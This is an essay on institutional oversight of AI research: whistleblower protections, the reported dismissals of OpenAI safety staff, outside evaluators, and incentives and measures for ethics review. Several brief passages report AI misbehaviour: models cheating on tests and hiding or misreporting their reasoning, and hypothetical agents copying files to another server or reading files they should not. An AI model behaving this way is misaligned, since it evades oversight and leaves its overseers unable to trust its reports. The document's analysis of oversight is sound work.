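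A 2020 study at George Washington University examined nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 US public companies and found that companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and fewer material lawsuits. Well-run companies may be better at both obeying the law and encouraging reports, so the study doesn't prove that the reports prevented anything. But the finding is a reason for executives not to treat a rise in reports as bad news.

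### What California requires, and the federal bill

California's SB 53 makes some of these arrangements a legal duty for developers of the most advanced models. As AIWI describes the law, such a company must provide an anonymous channel and must not retaliate. It also has to:

- update the reporter every month during an investigation
- report on the channel's use to its officers and directors every quarter
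- notify employees of their rights every year
- use a separate route when a report concerns senior leaders

AIWI found no explicit commitment to any of these four duties in OpenAI's policy. OpenAI may carry them out anyway, but an employee reading the policy wouldn't know what to expect. A single update within 30 days is also weaker than monthly updates, because an investigation can last six months.

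The California law protects fewer people than its supporters first wanted. It covers only "covered employees", those whose work involves dealing with critical safety risks. This definition is narrower than the one in SB 1047, the broader bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the narrower eligibility to late amendments. The law also sets a higher threshold than SB 1047 for what counts as protected information.

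This restriction makes little sense for AI research, where anyone who uses a model may be the first to see it do something dangerous. An engineer who maintains the computing cluster but has no responsibility for safety could notice an agent copying files to another server. OpenAI's policy lets all staff use the anonymous line, which AIWI praised, but an engineer the law doesn't cover would have to rely more on the company's promises.

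SB 53 also doesn't protect every kind of disclosure. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, explained in October that California whistleblowers are protected when they report to the government or internally, but generally not when they go to the press or a private organization.

Workers in the EU have somewhat broader rights. Under the Whistleblowing Directive of 2019, going public can be lawful if an earlier report led to no appropriate action in time, if the danger to the public is imminent, or if the authorities can't be trusted to protect the reporter or the evidence. The directive concerns breaches of EU law, so someone who objects to a release still has to identify an EU law that it might violate.

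In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with some bipartisan support. Congress had not passed it by August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues called on lawmakers to expand the proposals. The final law's usefulness will depend largely on which risks it covers. Iskander Haykel, a policy analyst at Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Transformer that protecting disclosures about public health might cover some catastrophic risks but would less clearly cover others, such as AI becoming too good at persuasion.

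Even under a broad law, the reason for a dismissal is hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody could prove that such a dismissal was retaliation. An employer with honest reasons would find it about as hard to convince the remaining staff that it wasn't.

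### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI faced the same difficulty again in the autumn, when it dismissed three safety staff. *The Wall Street Journal* first reported the dismissals on October 1. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Mikita Balesni had also worked on that investigation, and Jasmine Wang had helped lead the company's safety case work.

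OpenAI said that the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures and broken the trust its work depends on. It also said it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). On October 9 it added that an investigation had shown violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It did not describe the violations. *Bloomberg* reported that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which a company would have good reason to guard closely.

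The three researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, gave their account in a letter to OpenAI's safety committees on October 8. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they deny dealing with outsiders in ways that went beyond their jobs. They also deny leaking information to a news site about a new model design that might be harder to monitor.

Korbak says OpenAI told him, verbally but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. Balesni had been working with other companies on a commitment to keep models' reasoning readable to human monitors. According to the letter, he coordinated this with board members and executives, checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. He says OpenAI told him he had talked too much to outside safety organizations.

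Wang, by contrast, had permission to read an executive's email for recruiting. When she no longer needed access, she asked the IT department to remove it, but the department didn't. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and says she told the executive within minutes.

People outside OpenAI disagreed about the dismissals. Representative Greg Casar said it looked like OpenAI was firing whistleblowers. Koch and two coauthors argued that OpenAI had promised to share information with evaluators and then dismissed people for allegedly doing so (Koch, 2026, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*). Bullock withheld judgment on whether OpenAI had acted rightly, but he knew of no law that would protect a disclosure to an outside safety organization and thought there probably shouldn't be one (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*).

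The public evidence doesn't settle the dispute. It is suspicious that two of the three had worked on an investigation that embarrassed the company. But people in those jobs also had the most opportunities to share sensitive information with outsiders, so we would expect an honest case to involve them too. To judge between the accounts, an independent reviewer would need to see what each person shared, who received it, who had approved it and what the rules were at the time.

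OpenAI's handling of the dismissals probably did some damage whichever account is right. Korbak says a security guard took his badge and walked him out after the meeting. The letter describes former colleagues as afraid to speak. The three can't know that for certain, but it is easy to see why someone working with METR would become more cautious. If Wang's account is complete, other employees may also conclude that it is safer to close a misdirected email and say nothing.

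OpenAI could reduce this effect without publishing anyone's personnel file. It could give each dismissed person written reasons and let an outside reviewer check the evidence. It could tell the remaining staff which kinds of sharing are still allowed.

### Clear rules for working with outside evaluators

The two sides disagree most directly about whether the rules were clear. OpenAI refers to clear policies, while Korbak and colleagues write that internal policies on the Hugging Face investigation "were being developed in real time". Both could be partly right, because a company can have a clear rule against giving secrets to outsiders without making clear how it applies to an employee whose job is to explain the company's systems to an outsider.

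OpenAI's January policy would not have resolved this. It lists unauthorized disclosure to third parties as misconduct. It also lets staff report concerns to outside authorities without asking first, but defines those authorities as government bodies. METR is not a government body, but it was not an ordinary third party either, since OpenAI had invited it in. Whether Korbak could share a particular document therefore depended on what OpenAI had authorized. OpenAI's public statements do not identify the rule it thinks he broke.

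Anthropic's agreement with METR lets employees share confidential information, which avoids some of this uncertainty, but it still helps to know who decides doubtful cases.

On November 16, OpenAI announced a pilot in which staff from four outside organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, will assess its models or safeguards from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for discussions with employees, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Apollo's team of six will stay for four months. OpenAI also agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Outsiders can then discount a favorable report if the evaluators saw too little.

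Sam Altman promised outside researchers "employee level" access in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Transluce, for example, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests (Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). Narrow access makes evaluators less likely to find something the company hasn't thought of, but it helps staff, who can speak more freely if they know exactly which subjects they may discuss.

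Rules for embedded evaluators would not necessarily help someone in Balesni's position, who was negotiating with people at other companies. Any employee whose work involves outsiders should have a short written mandate that covers:

- the organizations and people they may talk to
- the subjects and kinds of documents they may share
- the information they must remove first
- a named person who decides doubtful cases within a day
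- a promise that sharing within these limits cannot be grounds for discipline

When an investigation starts suddenly, the company may only have time to write half a page. It can add to that text every few days, but it should apply each new restriction only to what employees share afterward.

### Staff fears about unreleased models

In November 2026, Axios reported on worries inside Anthropic and OpenAI that would be hard to express as an allegation of misconduct. For *AI employees sound alarm*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates at the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

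Employees with direct knowledge of the risks told Mills they feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety. Several felt that executives no longer appreciated how serious the dangers were. The technical worries were that models get better at cheating on their tests as they become more capable, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hide their reasoning or give a false account of it.

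OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe and that the company may hold back even when doing so hurts the company. Anthropic had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security.

Mills had two dozen sources, which is a lot for a news story, but they may not be representative because worried people have more reason to talk to a reporter. The sources were anonymous, so readers can't tell how many were employees or how senior they were. The story also doesn't show whether they had tried internal channels first. It does show that some of the most serious disagreements at these companies are about lawful decisions, such as whether to train the next model.

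A channel that handles one employee's report at a time may not suit a concern that hundreds of people share. The researchers' letter mentions that 394 OpenAI employees signed the petition "Pacing the Frontier". A company could let staff raise a concern jointly and require the board's committee to answer in writing once a set number have signed. Signing together also makes it harder to single anyone out, though people who sign by name give up the anonymity that some need.

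### Protecting secrets and openness in the same policy

OpenAI distinguishes between raising a concern and revealing trade secrets. When it published its policy, OpenAI (2026) cited its technology's implications for US national security and said that confidentiality agreements still bind current and former staff, subject to their right to make protected disclosures. The distinction is reasonable in principle, because an engineer who posts a detailed account of how a safeguard fails may help criminals get around it, and nobody can take the post back if the engineer turns out to be wrong. Executives also fear that staff will release secrets and call it whistleblowing.

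But secrecy can also hide the decisions that outsiders most need to know about. If only employees know that a model exists, a rule against telling anyone leaves the company to judge itself. A strict rule may not prevent leaks either. Transformer's reporter, who had worked with many whistleblowers, observed that almost all of them had tried an official channel without success before approaching the press or lawmakers. A company that answers concerns properly is therefore likely to have fewer leaks.

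The conflict gets easier to manage if a policy states what staff may tell each audience. This version is for a company, but a university could use most of it:

| Audience | What staff may share | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Internal reviewers and the board's committee | Everything relevant, including secret test results | The recipient limits access to those who need it |
| Government authorities | Whatever the law allows | No permission or advance notice needed |
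| Approved outside evaluators | Material within a written mandate | A named person decides doubtful cases |
| Independent experts | A technical question without confidential details | Staff may ask anonymously |
| The public | Their own opinions and the fact that they disagree | No secret technical details, except where the law protects the disclosure |

AIWI already runs a service for the fourth group, called Third Opinion, which lets insiders put questions to independent experts anonymously. The student with the bug-finding model could use it to ask, without sharing the model, how long blocks of this kind usually last. If the answer is "about a day", the student can take that expert estimate back to the board.

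Most companies will resist protecting employees who raise concerns publicly. An employee who says "I think we should not release this model" reveals that the model exists, and may move the share price. A company could reasonably ask staff to try an internal route first and wait a week or two for an answer, unless the danger is immediate. It shouldn't use equity or a lifelong nondisparagement agreement to keep former employees quiet after that. The policy also needs to override any conflicting contract, or employees will worry about the contract.

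A university needs to protect doctoral students from more than dismissal, because each depends on one supervisor for funding, authorship and references. It should be able to move a student who raises a concern to another supervisor without loss of funding, and to ask a second academic who knows the work to write a reference.

Finally, someone outside the chain of command should review any plan to dismiss a person who has raised a concern in the past year, or whose job is to work with outside evaluators. The manager would have to give written reasons and show that others had faced similar consequences for similar conduct. A person about to lose a job for poor work could raise a concern just to get this protection, and some will. But the review would delay a justified dismissal by only a week or two, and it would give the employer evidence that the dismissal was fair.

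## Giving researchers reasons to consult a review body

Protection against retaliation makes it safer to speak up, but a researcher who feels safe may still not bother to ask for a review. Consulting a review body takes time, delays the project and may end in a refusal, while most of the harm that a review prevents would have fallen on other people.

### What a review is worth to the researcher

Suppose a project has a 1 percent chance of causing 1,000 units of harm, and a review prevents half of such harms. The review is then worth 5 units to society (0.01 × 1,000 × 0.5). If the researcher would bear 1 percent of the harm, perhaps through a damaged reputation, the review is worth only 0.05 units to that researcher, who also loses 2 units in time and delay. A researcher who weighs only personal gains and losses will skip the review, although society, including the researcher, would gain 3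 units from it.

Training can make researchers take a risk more seriously, but it cannot close a gap this large. If the researcher comes to think the harm is three times as likely, the review is worth 0.15 units, which is still far below 2. The perceived chance of harm would have to reach 40 percent before consulting paid off. Other changes work better:

| Change | Researcher's gain or loss from consulting |
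|---|---|
| None | −1.95 |
| Perceived risk triples | −1.85 |
| Cost falls from 2 units to 0.5 | −0.45 |
| Cost falls to 0.5, and the advice improves the project by 1 unit | +0.55 |
| Cost stays at 2, and the advice improves the project by 3 units | +1.05 |
| Skipping review carries a 10 percent chance of a 30-unit penalty | +1.05 |
| A project worth 20 units to the researcher cannot start without review | +18.05 |

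The last row assumes that the board approves the project. A gate has by far the largest effect because the whole project depends on passing it.

Most researchers are less selfish than this. Someone who gave harm to strangers about 40 percent as much weight as harm to themselves would consult without any incentive. But an institution can't count on every researcher to care that much, and those who care least may run the projects that most need review.

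The example also shows why a gate should cover only projects that triage has picked out. If only one project in ten carried this risk and the others carried none, the average review would be worth 0.5 units and still cost 2.

### Gates on money and computing power

*Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* describes funding as a rare opportunity for a university to get AI researchers to consult a review body, since most of their work needs no other approval. Checklists and drop-in sessions reach only the people who choose to use them. Companies have no grants to withhold, so the paper suggests they could make other resources conditional on review, such as permission to hire an intern or new staff.

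A grant condition like Stanford's applies only once, near the start of a project, and only to researchers who need that grant. It also gives applicants a reason to write what they think the panel wants to read. Stanford's panelists tended to act as reviewers rather than coaches, which probably strengthens that incentive.

A gate on computing power can reach projects that have no new grant, and it can apply again whenever a project grows. The manager of a cluster refuses to start a large training run without a review number. An institution can easily enforce this on its own machines, but enforcement is hard elsewhere because a group can rent computers online with a credit card. The gate also misses projects that need little computing power, which might include the bug-finding model. Published evidence on such gates is scarce, so the case for them rests mostly on reasoning. An institution that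 tries one should let a project keep its place in the queue during the review, since a three-day review could otherwise delay the group by a month.

### Publication gates at machine-learning conferences

Much more evidence exists on publication, because the main machine-learning conferences have experimented with it since 2020. A paper at NeurIPS, one of the largest of these conferences, can establish a young researcher's career. In 2020 the organizers required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering possible harms as well as benefits.

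Nearly everyone complied, but mostly with little effort. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) examined the statements in all 1,898 accepted papers. Authors opted out in about 10 percent of papers, for instance by declaring the requirement "not applicable", and in 25 percent of theory papers. The average statement was 169 words long, and authors tended to write more about benefits than harms. In a separate survey cited in the paper, the vast majority of authors had spent less than two hours on the statement, and just under half had spent less than one.

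Some authors took the statements seriously. The paper on GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, had a statement of more than 4,000 words on misuse, fairness and energy use, and 16 percent of the surveyed authors had asked someone outside their team for help. But a careless statement had almost no consequences for its author, and Ashurst and colleagues concluded that the process in many ways "incentivised minimal engagement".

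According to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, the organizers also sent ethics advisers 13 papers that had strong technical reviews but that a reviewer had flagged. The conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the statement or removed problematic data. *Examining responsibility and deliberation* (2022) dates the power to reject a paper solely on ethical grounds to 2021, but the 2020 organizers attributed the four rejections to "ethical considerations", in a passage quoted by the blog Computational Complexity (2021).

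In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the statement with a checklist and sent every flagged paper to ethics reviewers. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 papers. The conference rejected one on ethical grounds and accepted eight with conditions.

An experiment that year showed how inconsistent the flags were. Two independent committees reviewed the same 882 papers. One flagged 23 and the other 22, with only three in common. Random flagging would have produced an overlap of about 0.6 papers (23 × 22 / 882), so the flags were not purely random. Still, an author whose paper was flagged could reasonably blame bad luck.

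Reviewers also raised many false alarms. In 2022, they flagged 419 papers in the main program, 103 of which had no apparent ethical problem, according to *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022). They gave no explanation for more than 112 flags. The following year, NeurIPS (2023) interpreted a fall in the share of flagged papers, from 4.37 to 3.77 percent, as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. Reviewers flag papers too erratically for such a small change to support that conclusion.

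### Whether authors changed their research

The best evidence on what authors do after a flag comes from ICLR, another large conference, which publishes rejected papers along with their reviews. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, found 446 flagged papers that ICLR had rejected or the authors had withdrawn, and that later appeared elsewhere. They compared the two versions of each:

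| Change related to the concern | Papers |
|---|---|
| None that they could see | 217 |
| Mainly wording, such as a longer discussion of harms | 153 |
| Methods, procedures or both | 76 |

Authors changed the substance of only 17 percent of the papers, for example by removing identifying details or adding a safety test. Nishi and colleagues read 25 cases more closely and found that authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after a rejection.

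Given the false alarms at NeurIPS, some of the 83 percent of authors probably had nothing to fix in their papers, so the figure doesn't measure how many ignored a real danger. The study also can't detect projects that authors abandoned because of a flag.

Authors responded much better when acceptance depended on their response. All eight papers that NeurIPS accepted with conditions in 2021 eventually got in, as did six of seven at NAACL, a conference on language processing, according to NAACL's *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* (2021). Organizers tend to set conditions on papers with problems that authors can fix, which makes the method look more effective than it is. But a university review body could also use it, by approving a project and withholding part of the money, or the right to release the model, until the researchers meet its conditions.

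### What the conferences do in 2026

NeurIPS still requires the checklist, but authors no longer need a separate section on impact. According to the NeurIPS (2026) handbook, ethics reviewers only advise, but the program chairs may reject a paper on ethical grounds in extreme cases. In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) describes the process as neither disciplinary nor punitive and promises not to label flagged papers publicly.

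The handbook also tells reviewers that authors who are open about possible harms should be "rewarded rather than punished", and that a "no" on the checklist is usually no reason to reject a paper. Authors therefore risk little by answering honestly. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026), a paper on statistical testing, answers "No" to the question of whether it discusses both positive and negative impacts, and explains that it does not address any negative ones. That is probably harmless for a statistics paper, but the same leniency would let the group with the bug-finding model give the same answer.

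Authors can also answer a checklist honestly but carelessly. EMNLP, another language-processing conference, published the checklists of its accepted papers in 2025. Jinnath and Zhao (2026) analyzed them in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* and judged that 53 percent of authors dismissed the potential risks of their work. They rated 44.9 percent of the explanations for a "no" as poor or in bad faith, often because the explanation was very short or empty. Six percent of checklists contained contradictory answers. Some authors may have been right to dismiss risks, since a paper on grammar, for example, may have no dangerous use, but the contradictions are harder to excuse.

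*Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) argues that long checklists teach researchers to see ethics as bureaucracy, and proposes collecting ethics statements a week before the paper is due. That might improve the statements, but a week is too short to change the research. Nishi and colleagues would go further and require an ethics submission before the full paper, while authors can still change their data and experiments.

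A conference also has less control than it seems to, because NeurIPS lets authors post their papers online before it has reviewed them. The student's group could release its model on Friday and submit the paper months later. Reviewing papers before publication protects a conference's reputation fairly well, but a dangerous model has to be reviewed before it is released.

### How researchers get around ethics committees

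Requiring researchers to submit a form for review doesn't ensure that they fill it in honestly. Decades of compulsory ethics review in medicine and psychology show how researchers respond when they find the process slow or unfair.

Researchers don't usually start out hostile to ethics review. Most of the health researchers interviewed for *How ethics committees and requirements are structuring health research in the Philippines* had first approached it with "eager cooperation". They complained about time, paperwork and standards designed for clinical trials.

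Patricia Keith-Spiegel and Gerald Koocher surveyed US researchers anonymously about their dealings with IRBs. In *The IRB paradox* (2005) they argue that overzealous boards may encourage investigators who feel unjustly treated to deceive, and that the boards will rarely detect it. *Fairness and common sense can ease tensions* (2006) describes some of the replies. Some investigators padded their applications with boring details and left out the controversial parts. One routinely began collecting data before approval because the reviews took too long. Another lost two appeals, then submitted a paper with made-up data to a journal and reported that the procedures had followed the board's rules.

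Other researchers avoid review by changing what they study. For *The Ethics Police?*, Klitzman (2011) interviewed 46 leaders and members of IRBs at 34 US institutions. One said that some faculty had learned to design projects that would not need review, and so did not study children or other vulnerable groups. The interviewee gave observing schoolyard bullying as an example of research this prevented. A strict AI board could likewise deter researchers, including those who want to build defenses, from studying dangerous capabilities.

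This evidence shows that some researchers avoid review, but not how often. Between 400 and 600 of more than 1,000 people answered the survey, and those with a grievance had more reason to reply. Klitzman heard about researchers' behavior from the boards rather than the researchers themselves.

The two sides also disagree about who is at fault. Several of Klitzman's interviewees thought they had little power because they were only following regulations, while researchers saw them as people who could delay or stop their work. One administrator complained that investigators had submitted a study seven months late and then blamed the board for delays.

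Unexplained decisions seem to be especially damaging. Spellecy and May, who had both served on IRBs, cite in *More Than Cheating* (2012) a review of 43 studies in which boards differed in how they applied the rules, how long they took and what they decided. They point out that boards most often ask for minor changes to the wording of consent forms. They propose that boards presume an application is adequate and demand a change only when they can show it is needed.

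An AI board could adopt that rule by naming the harm each condition should prevent. If the members can't name one, they should drop the condition. The board can also ask researchers whether they think the board is fair. Keith-Spiegel and Koocher developed a questionnaire for this purpose, and Keith-Spiegel estimated that 40 or 50 universities were using it, according to *Over-regulating can put subjects at risk*.

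### Does compulsion weaken the motive to cooperate?

Researchers who have to attend a review may start to focus on what the board will accept instead of what could go wrong. Spellecy and May draw on legal philosophy to make a related argument, that rules guide behavior poorly if the people under them find them unclear, inconsistent or too burdensome to respect.

In the earlier example, suppose 100 projects carry the same risk, and ten researchers consult voluntarily and hide nothing. Their reviews are worth 50 units and cost them 20, for a net gain of 30. With a gate, all 100 researchers consult, at a cost of 200. Suppose a review prevents only 10 percent of harms instead of half when a researcher hides the worst details, so it is worth 1 unit instead of 5. The gate then does better than the voluntary system only if at least 33 of the 100 researchers are candid.

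If each review placed a burden of 1 unit on the researcher instead of 2, the gate would need only 11 candid researchers. Lighter reviews therefore matter even when review is mandatory. They would probably also make researchers more candid, since much of the deceit in the IRB studies came from frustration with delay.

Compulsory review can make researchers less willing to consult the board, but it is usually justified for serious hazards. In the example, 90 researchers would not have come at all, so they had little willingness to lose. A heavy-handed board might, however, alienate the ten volunteers. An institution can limit the damage by making review compulsory only in the upper tiers and letting everyone else ask for help when they want it.

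### Fast advice

The simplest way to offer help is to have a named reviewer who answers questions within a working day, without a form. The reviewer can tell researchers to go ahead, to change something specific or to apply for a full review. The student with the bug-finding model could ask on Wednesday and hear on Thursday that the group can publish its test scores and keep the model offline. The group could still publish its paper, which would give the supervisor a reason to listen.

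Koocher's ideal board helps researchers adjust a study until it is acceptable. He doesn't consider this help a conflict of interest, as some board members do, because their job is to ensure good, safe research. Luccioni and colleagues report that people involved in the review process at NeurIPS in 2022 suggested regular "office hours" for reviewers with questions about ethics. Neither source measures whether quick advice brings in more projects, but both are consistent with the evidence that delay drives people away.

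Researchers won't return to a review body unless its advice is good. One author told Nishi and colleagues that reviewers kept objecting to text the authors had already changed. The body may also need to promote its services. Issues in Science and Technology's *Research Ethics From the Inside* describes a research firm whose leaders expected its IRB to persuade staff and clients to send it more projects.

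If an adviser informally says a project sounds fine after hearing only part of it, the researcher may later treat this as approval. The adviser should therefore send a two-line note recording what the researcher described and how the adviser answered. An adviser who helps design a project should not vote on it later.

### Protection and credit

A researcher may worry that a written question about a hazard will later be used as proof that they knew about it, which would make asking riskier than keeping quiet. An institution can remove this fear by promising not to discipline anyone who described a project fully and followed the board's conditions, even if the project causes harm. The institution would take responsibility for the decision. It can't waive the law or stop outsiders from suing, but it could pay for the researcher's defense.

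The closest precedent for protecting researchers who bring their plans to a review body is the protection for pilots who report their own mistakes, though that covers errors rather than plans. Researchers may treat approval as the end of their responsibility, so they should lose their protection if they hid something important or failed to report a new hazard.

Credit toward promotion would make up for some of what a researcher can lose through a review. At present, a researcher who finds that a result is too dangerous to publish may get no credit for a year's work. The review body could certify in a confidential letter that the work was sound and that withholding it was the right decision, and the promotion committee could then count the work as it would a paper. Direct evidence that such credit works is hard to find. If committees counted consultations, researchers would bring trivial projects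 just to earn credit. It is safer to reward a documented change to a project or good service as a reviewer.

### Penalties for bypassing review

A penalty's deterrent effect depends on its size and the chance of detection. If an institution detects one bypass in ten, the penalty in the example has to exceed 19.5 units to outweigh the burden of consulting. If it detects half, 4 units is enough. Checking computing records and public repositories is therefore better than threatening severe punishment, which colleagues may hesitate to impose.

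NeurIPS can punish violations of its code of ethics by withdrawing a publication or informing the author's institution. It has more experience penalizing neglect of peer review. Under a 2025 policy, authors who were late with their own reviewing could temporarily lose access to the reviews of their papers. In 11 cases, the organizers reversed decisions on papers because a coauthor had been grossly negligent as a reviewer, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). The organizers did not report whether reviewing improved. The policy also penalized coauthors who had done nothing wrong.

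The temporary penalty is the better model because it ends as soon as the person does the overdue work. An institution could suspend a researcher's access to the computing cluster until they submit the missing form, and it would not have to decide whether the omission was deliberate.

Institutions should reserve heavier penalties for lying to the board. A researcher who skipped a review and comes forward a month later should face little or no punishment, since otherwise the safest choice is to stay silent.

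### When careful institutions lose out

Good incentives inside one institution may not be enough if its competitors have no review. Suppose two laboratories with even chances race for a result worth 20 units, so each has an expected payoff of 10. If only one holds a review, it spends 2 units on it, and the delay cuts its chance of winning to 40 percent. Its expected payoff falls to 6, while its rival's rises to 12. If both hold reviews, their chances stay even and each expects 8, so each loses half as much as a laboratory that reviews alone.

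Researchers and their institutions respond to such differences. At one institution in Klitzman's study, complaints about delay led leaders to send protocols to a for-profit board. The chair of the local board thought much of the delay came from other offices, such as the contracts office. Competition on speed can make a slow board improve, but a board that depends on fees or goodwill also has a reason to approve too much.

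A researcher can also take a project from one board to another until one approves it, which Spellecy and May call "IRB shopping". The US Food and Drug Administration considered banning the practice but decided against it. Similarly, when a conference flags an AI paper, the researchers can submit it to another conference, which may never learn of the flag.

Common rules reduce the advantage of being careless. A funder can require the same review of every university that applies, and the White House accord sets the same expectations for six AI companies but carries no penalties. Institutions can also agree to ask whether another board has already seen a project. Nishi and colleagues want conferences to require authors to disclose earlier ethics flags confidentially, and to let an independent reviewer judge whether the concern still applies. The new conference would not have to accept the earlier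 verdict, which matters because many flags are mistaken.

The duty to disclose should begin when a researcher submits a project, whether or not the board reaches a decision. US regulations already require disclosure of an earlier rejection for one kind of study, emergency research without informed consent. Spellecy and May cite a report that a trial's sponsors or investigators withdrew it from one board just before it was likely to be rejected, so that they would have nothing to disclose to the other boards.

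## Checking that oversight works

An institution can have trained staff, a review board and a reporting channel without knowing whether they prevent any harm. The number of reports is the easiest figure to collect, but it is a poor guide because it leaves out the hazards that nobody reported. Suppose two institutes each receive ten reports in a year. If the first had 12 hazards and the second had 100, staff reported nearly all the hazards at the first but only one in ten at the second.

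Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. If reports fall from 40 a year to 20, the work may have become safer, or people may be reporting less because a colleague got into trouble. If reports rise, a new course may have taught staff to recognize hazards they used to miss. Similarly, a board that never refuses a project may be dealing with careful researchers, or it may be approving whatever it receives.

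### A measure for each step

It is more informative to measure each step between noticing a hazard and acting on it:

| Step | Measure | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Share of hazards found late, after the test or review that should have caught them | A thorough search turns up old hazards and makes the figure look worse |
| Reporting | Share of staff who can name the channel and a second contact | People may know the number and be afraid to call it |
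| Review | Share of projects that changed in substance because of the review | A board can raise the figure by demanding trivial changes |
| Action | Time from the first sighting to the step that removed the danger | Managers may start the clock at the formal report |

The last measure depends heavily on its starting point. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI took hours to act counting from the final alert, but nearly eight weeks counting from the first sighting. An institution should also look at its slowest cases. If nine reports take a day each and the tenth takes 60 days, the median is one day, which doesn't reflect the case that most needs attention.

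*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's document, notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the classifiers it uses against chemical and biological misuse. Such a late discovery reflects badly on the controls but well on whoever found the problem. The safety office should therefore record when each hazard began, when someone found it and how.

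The office can ask a random sample of staff to name the reporting channel. If 30 out of 50 can, the share in a large institution is probably between 46 and 74 percent, which is precise enough to show that many people would not know whom to call.

Comparing project plans from before and after a review is a better way to measure its effect than asking researchers. At Stanford, most surveyed researchers said the review had influenced their project, but few of those interviewed could name a concrete change. Someone outside the review board should make the comparison, and nobody's bonus should depend on the result.

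### Estimating the hazards nobody reported

An institution can estimate how many hazards it has missed by searching for them in two separate ways and checking how many hazards both searches found. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then see how many fish in a second catch have marks.

Suppose staff report 30 hazards in a year. Auditors who have not seen those reports find 20, and six hazards are on both lists. The auditors found six of the 30 that staff had reported, or a fifth. If they also found a fifth of all the hazards, their 20 imply a total of 100:

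total ≈ (staff reports × audit findings) / hazards on both lists = 30 × 20 / 6 = 100

Staff therefore reported about 30 percent of the hazards. The two lists together contain 44, so about 56 are still unknown.

The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- Both searches cover the same projects and period, and hazards do not appear or disappear between them.
- A report from staff does not make the auditors more or less likely to find the same hazard.
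- In at least one of the searches, every hazard has about the same chance of being found.
- People can tell when two entries describe the same hazard.

The third assumption is the least realistic. An agent that crashes a server is easy to notice, while one that quietly reads a file it shouldn't is hard to notice for staff and auditors alike. If both groups tend to find the same easy cases, the overlap is large and the total comes out too low. Here is one way to get exactly the same figures from 140 hazards:

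| | Actual number | Staff report | Auditors find | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to notice | 40 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| Hard to notice | 100 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| All | 140 | 30 | 20 | 6 |

The formula still gives 100, although staff reported only 21 percent of the hazards. It gives the right answers, 40 and 100, when applied to each row separately, but the second answer relies on a single match. Hazards that neither group could ever find do not affect any of these numbers.

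Other mistakes push the estimate up. If auditors avoid projects that staff have already reported, the overlap shrinks. If they fail to recognize two of the six matches, the estimate rises to 150.

With so few matches, chance also affects the estimate. A standard correction for small samples lowers it to 92, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 46 to 138. Even if all the assumptions hold, staff may have reported between about a fifth and two-thirds of the hazards. That range is too wide to set a target, but it gives a director reason not to treat the 30 reports as the whole problem.

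### Planting test cases

Another way to check an oversight system is to give it a hazardous case for which the right decision is already known. In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, reported that it had tested three commercial IRBs by inventing a medical device company and sending them a proposal to test a fictitious surgical gel on people. Two boards refused, but the third approved the study unanimously. Three boards are too few to estimate a failure rate, but the test found a failure that would have appeared in the approving board's own records as an ordinary approval.

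A university could send its AI board two mock proposals a year. One might describe a bug-finding model as a tool for defenders, with no human subjects, and put the model's first working attack in an appendix. The organizer would check whether any reviewer mentioned the attack, and whether the board's conditions would have kept the model offline. A harmless proposal in the same batch would show whether the board objects to everything.

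Board members should know that some proposals are tests, but not which ones. The organizer should tell them right after the vote that a proposal was a test, because they have spent hours on a project that does not exist. If two readers spend six hours each, one test takes 12 hours, which is a lot to ask of volunteers.

A perfect score can also make a board look more reliable than it is. A board that catches 75 percent of such hazards would catch ten in a row about 6 percent of the time, and running ten tests at two a year would take five years. Planted proposals are therefore better for exposing serious weaknesses than for measuring small improvements.

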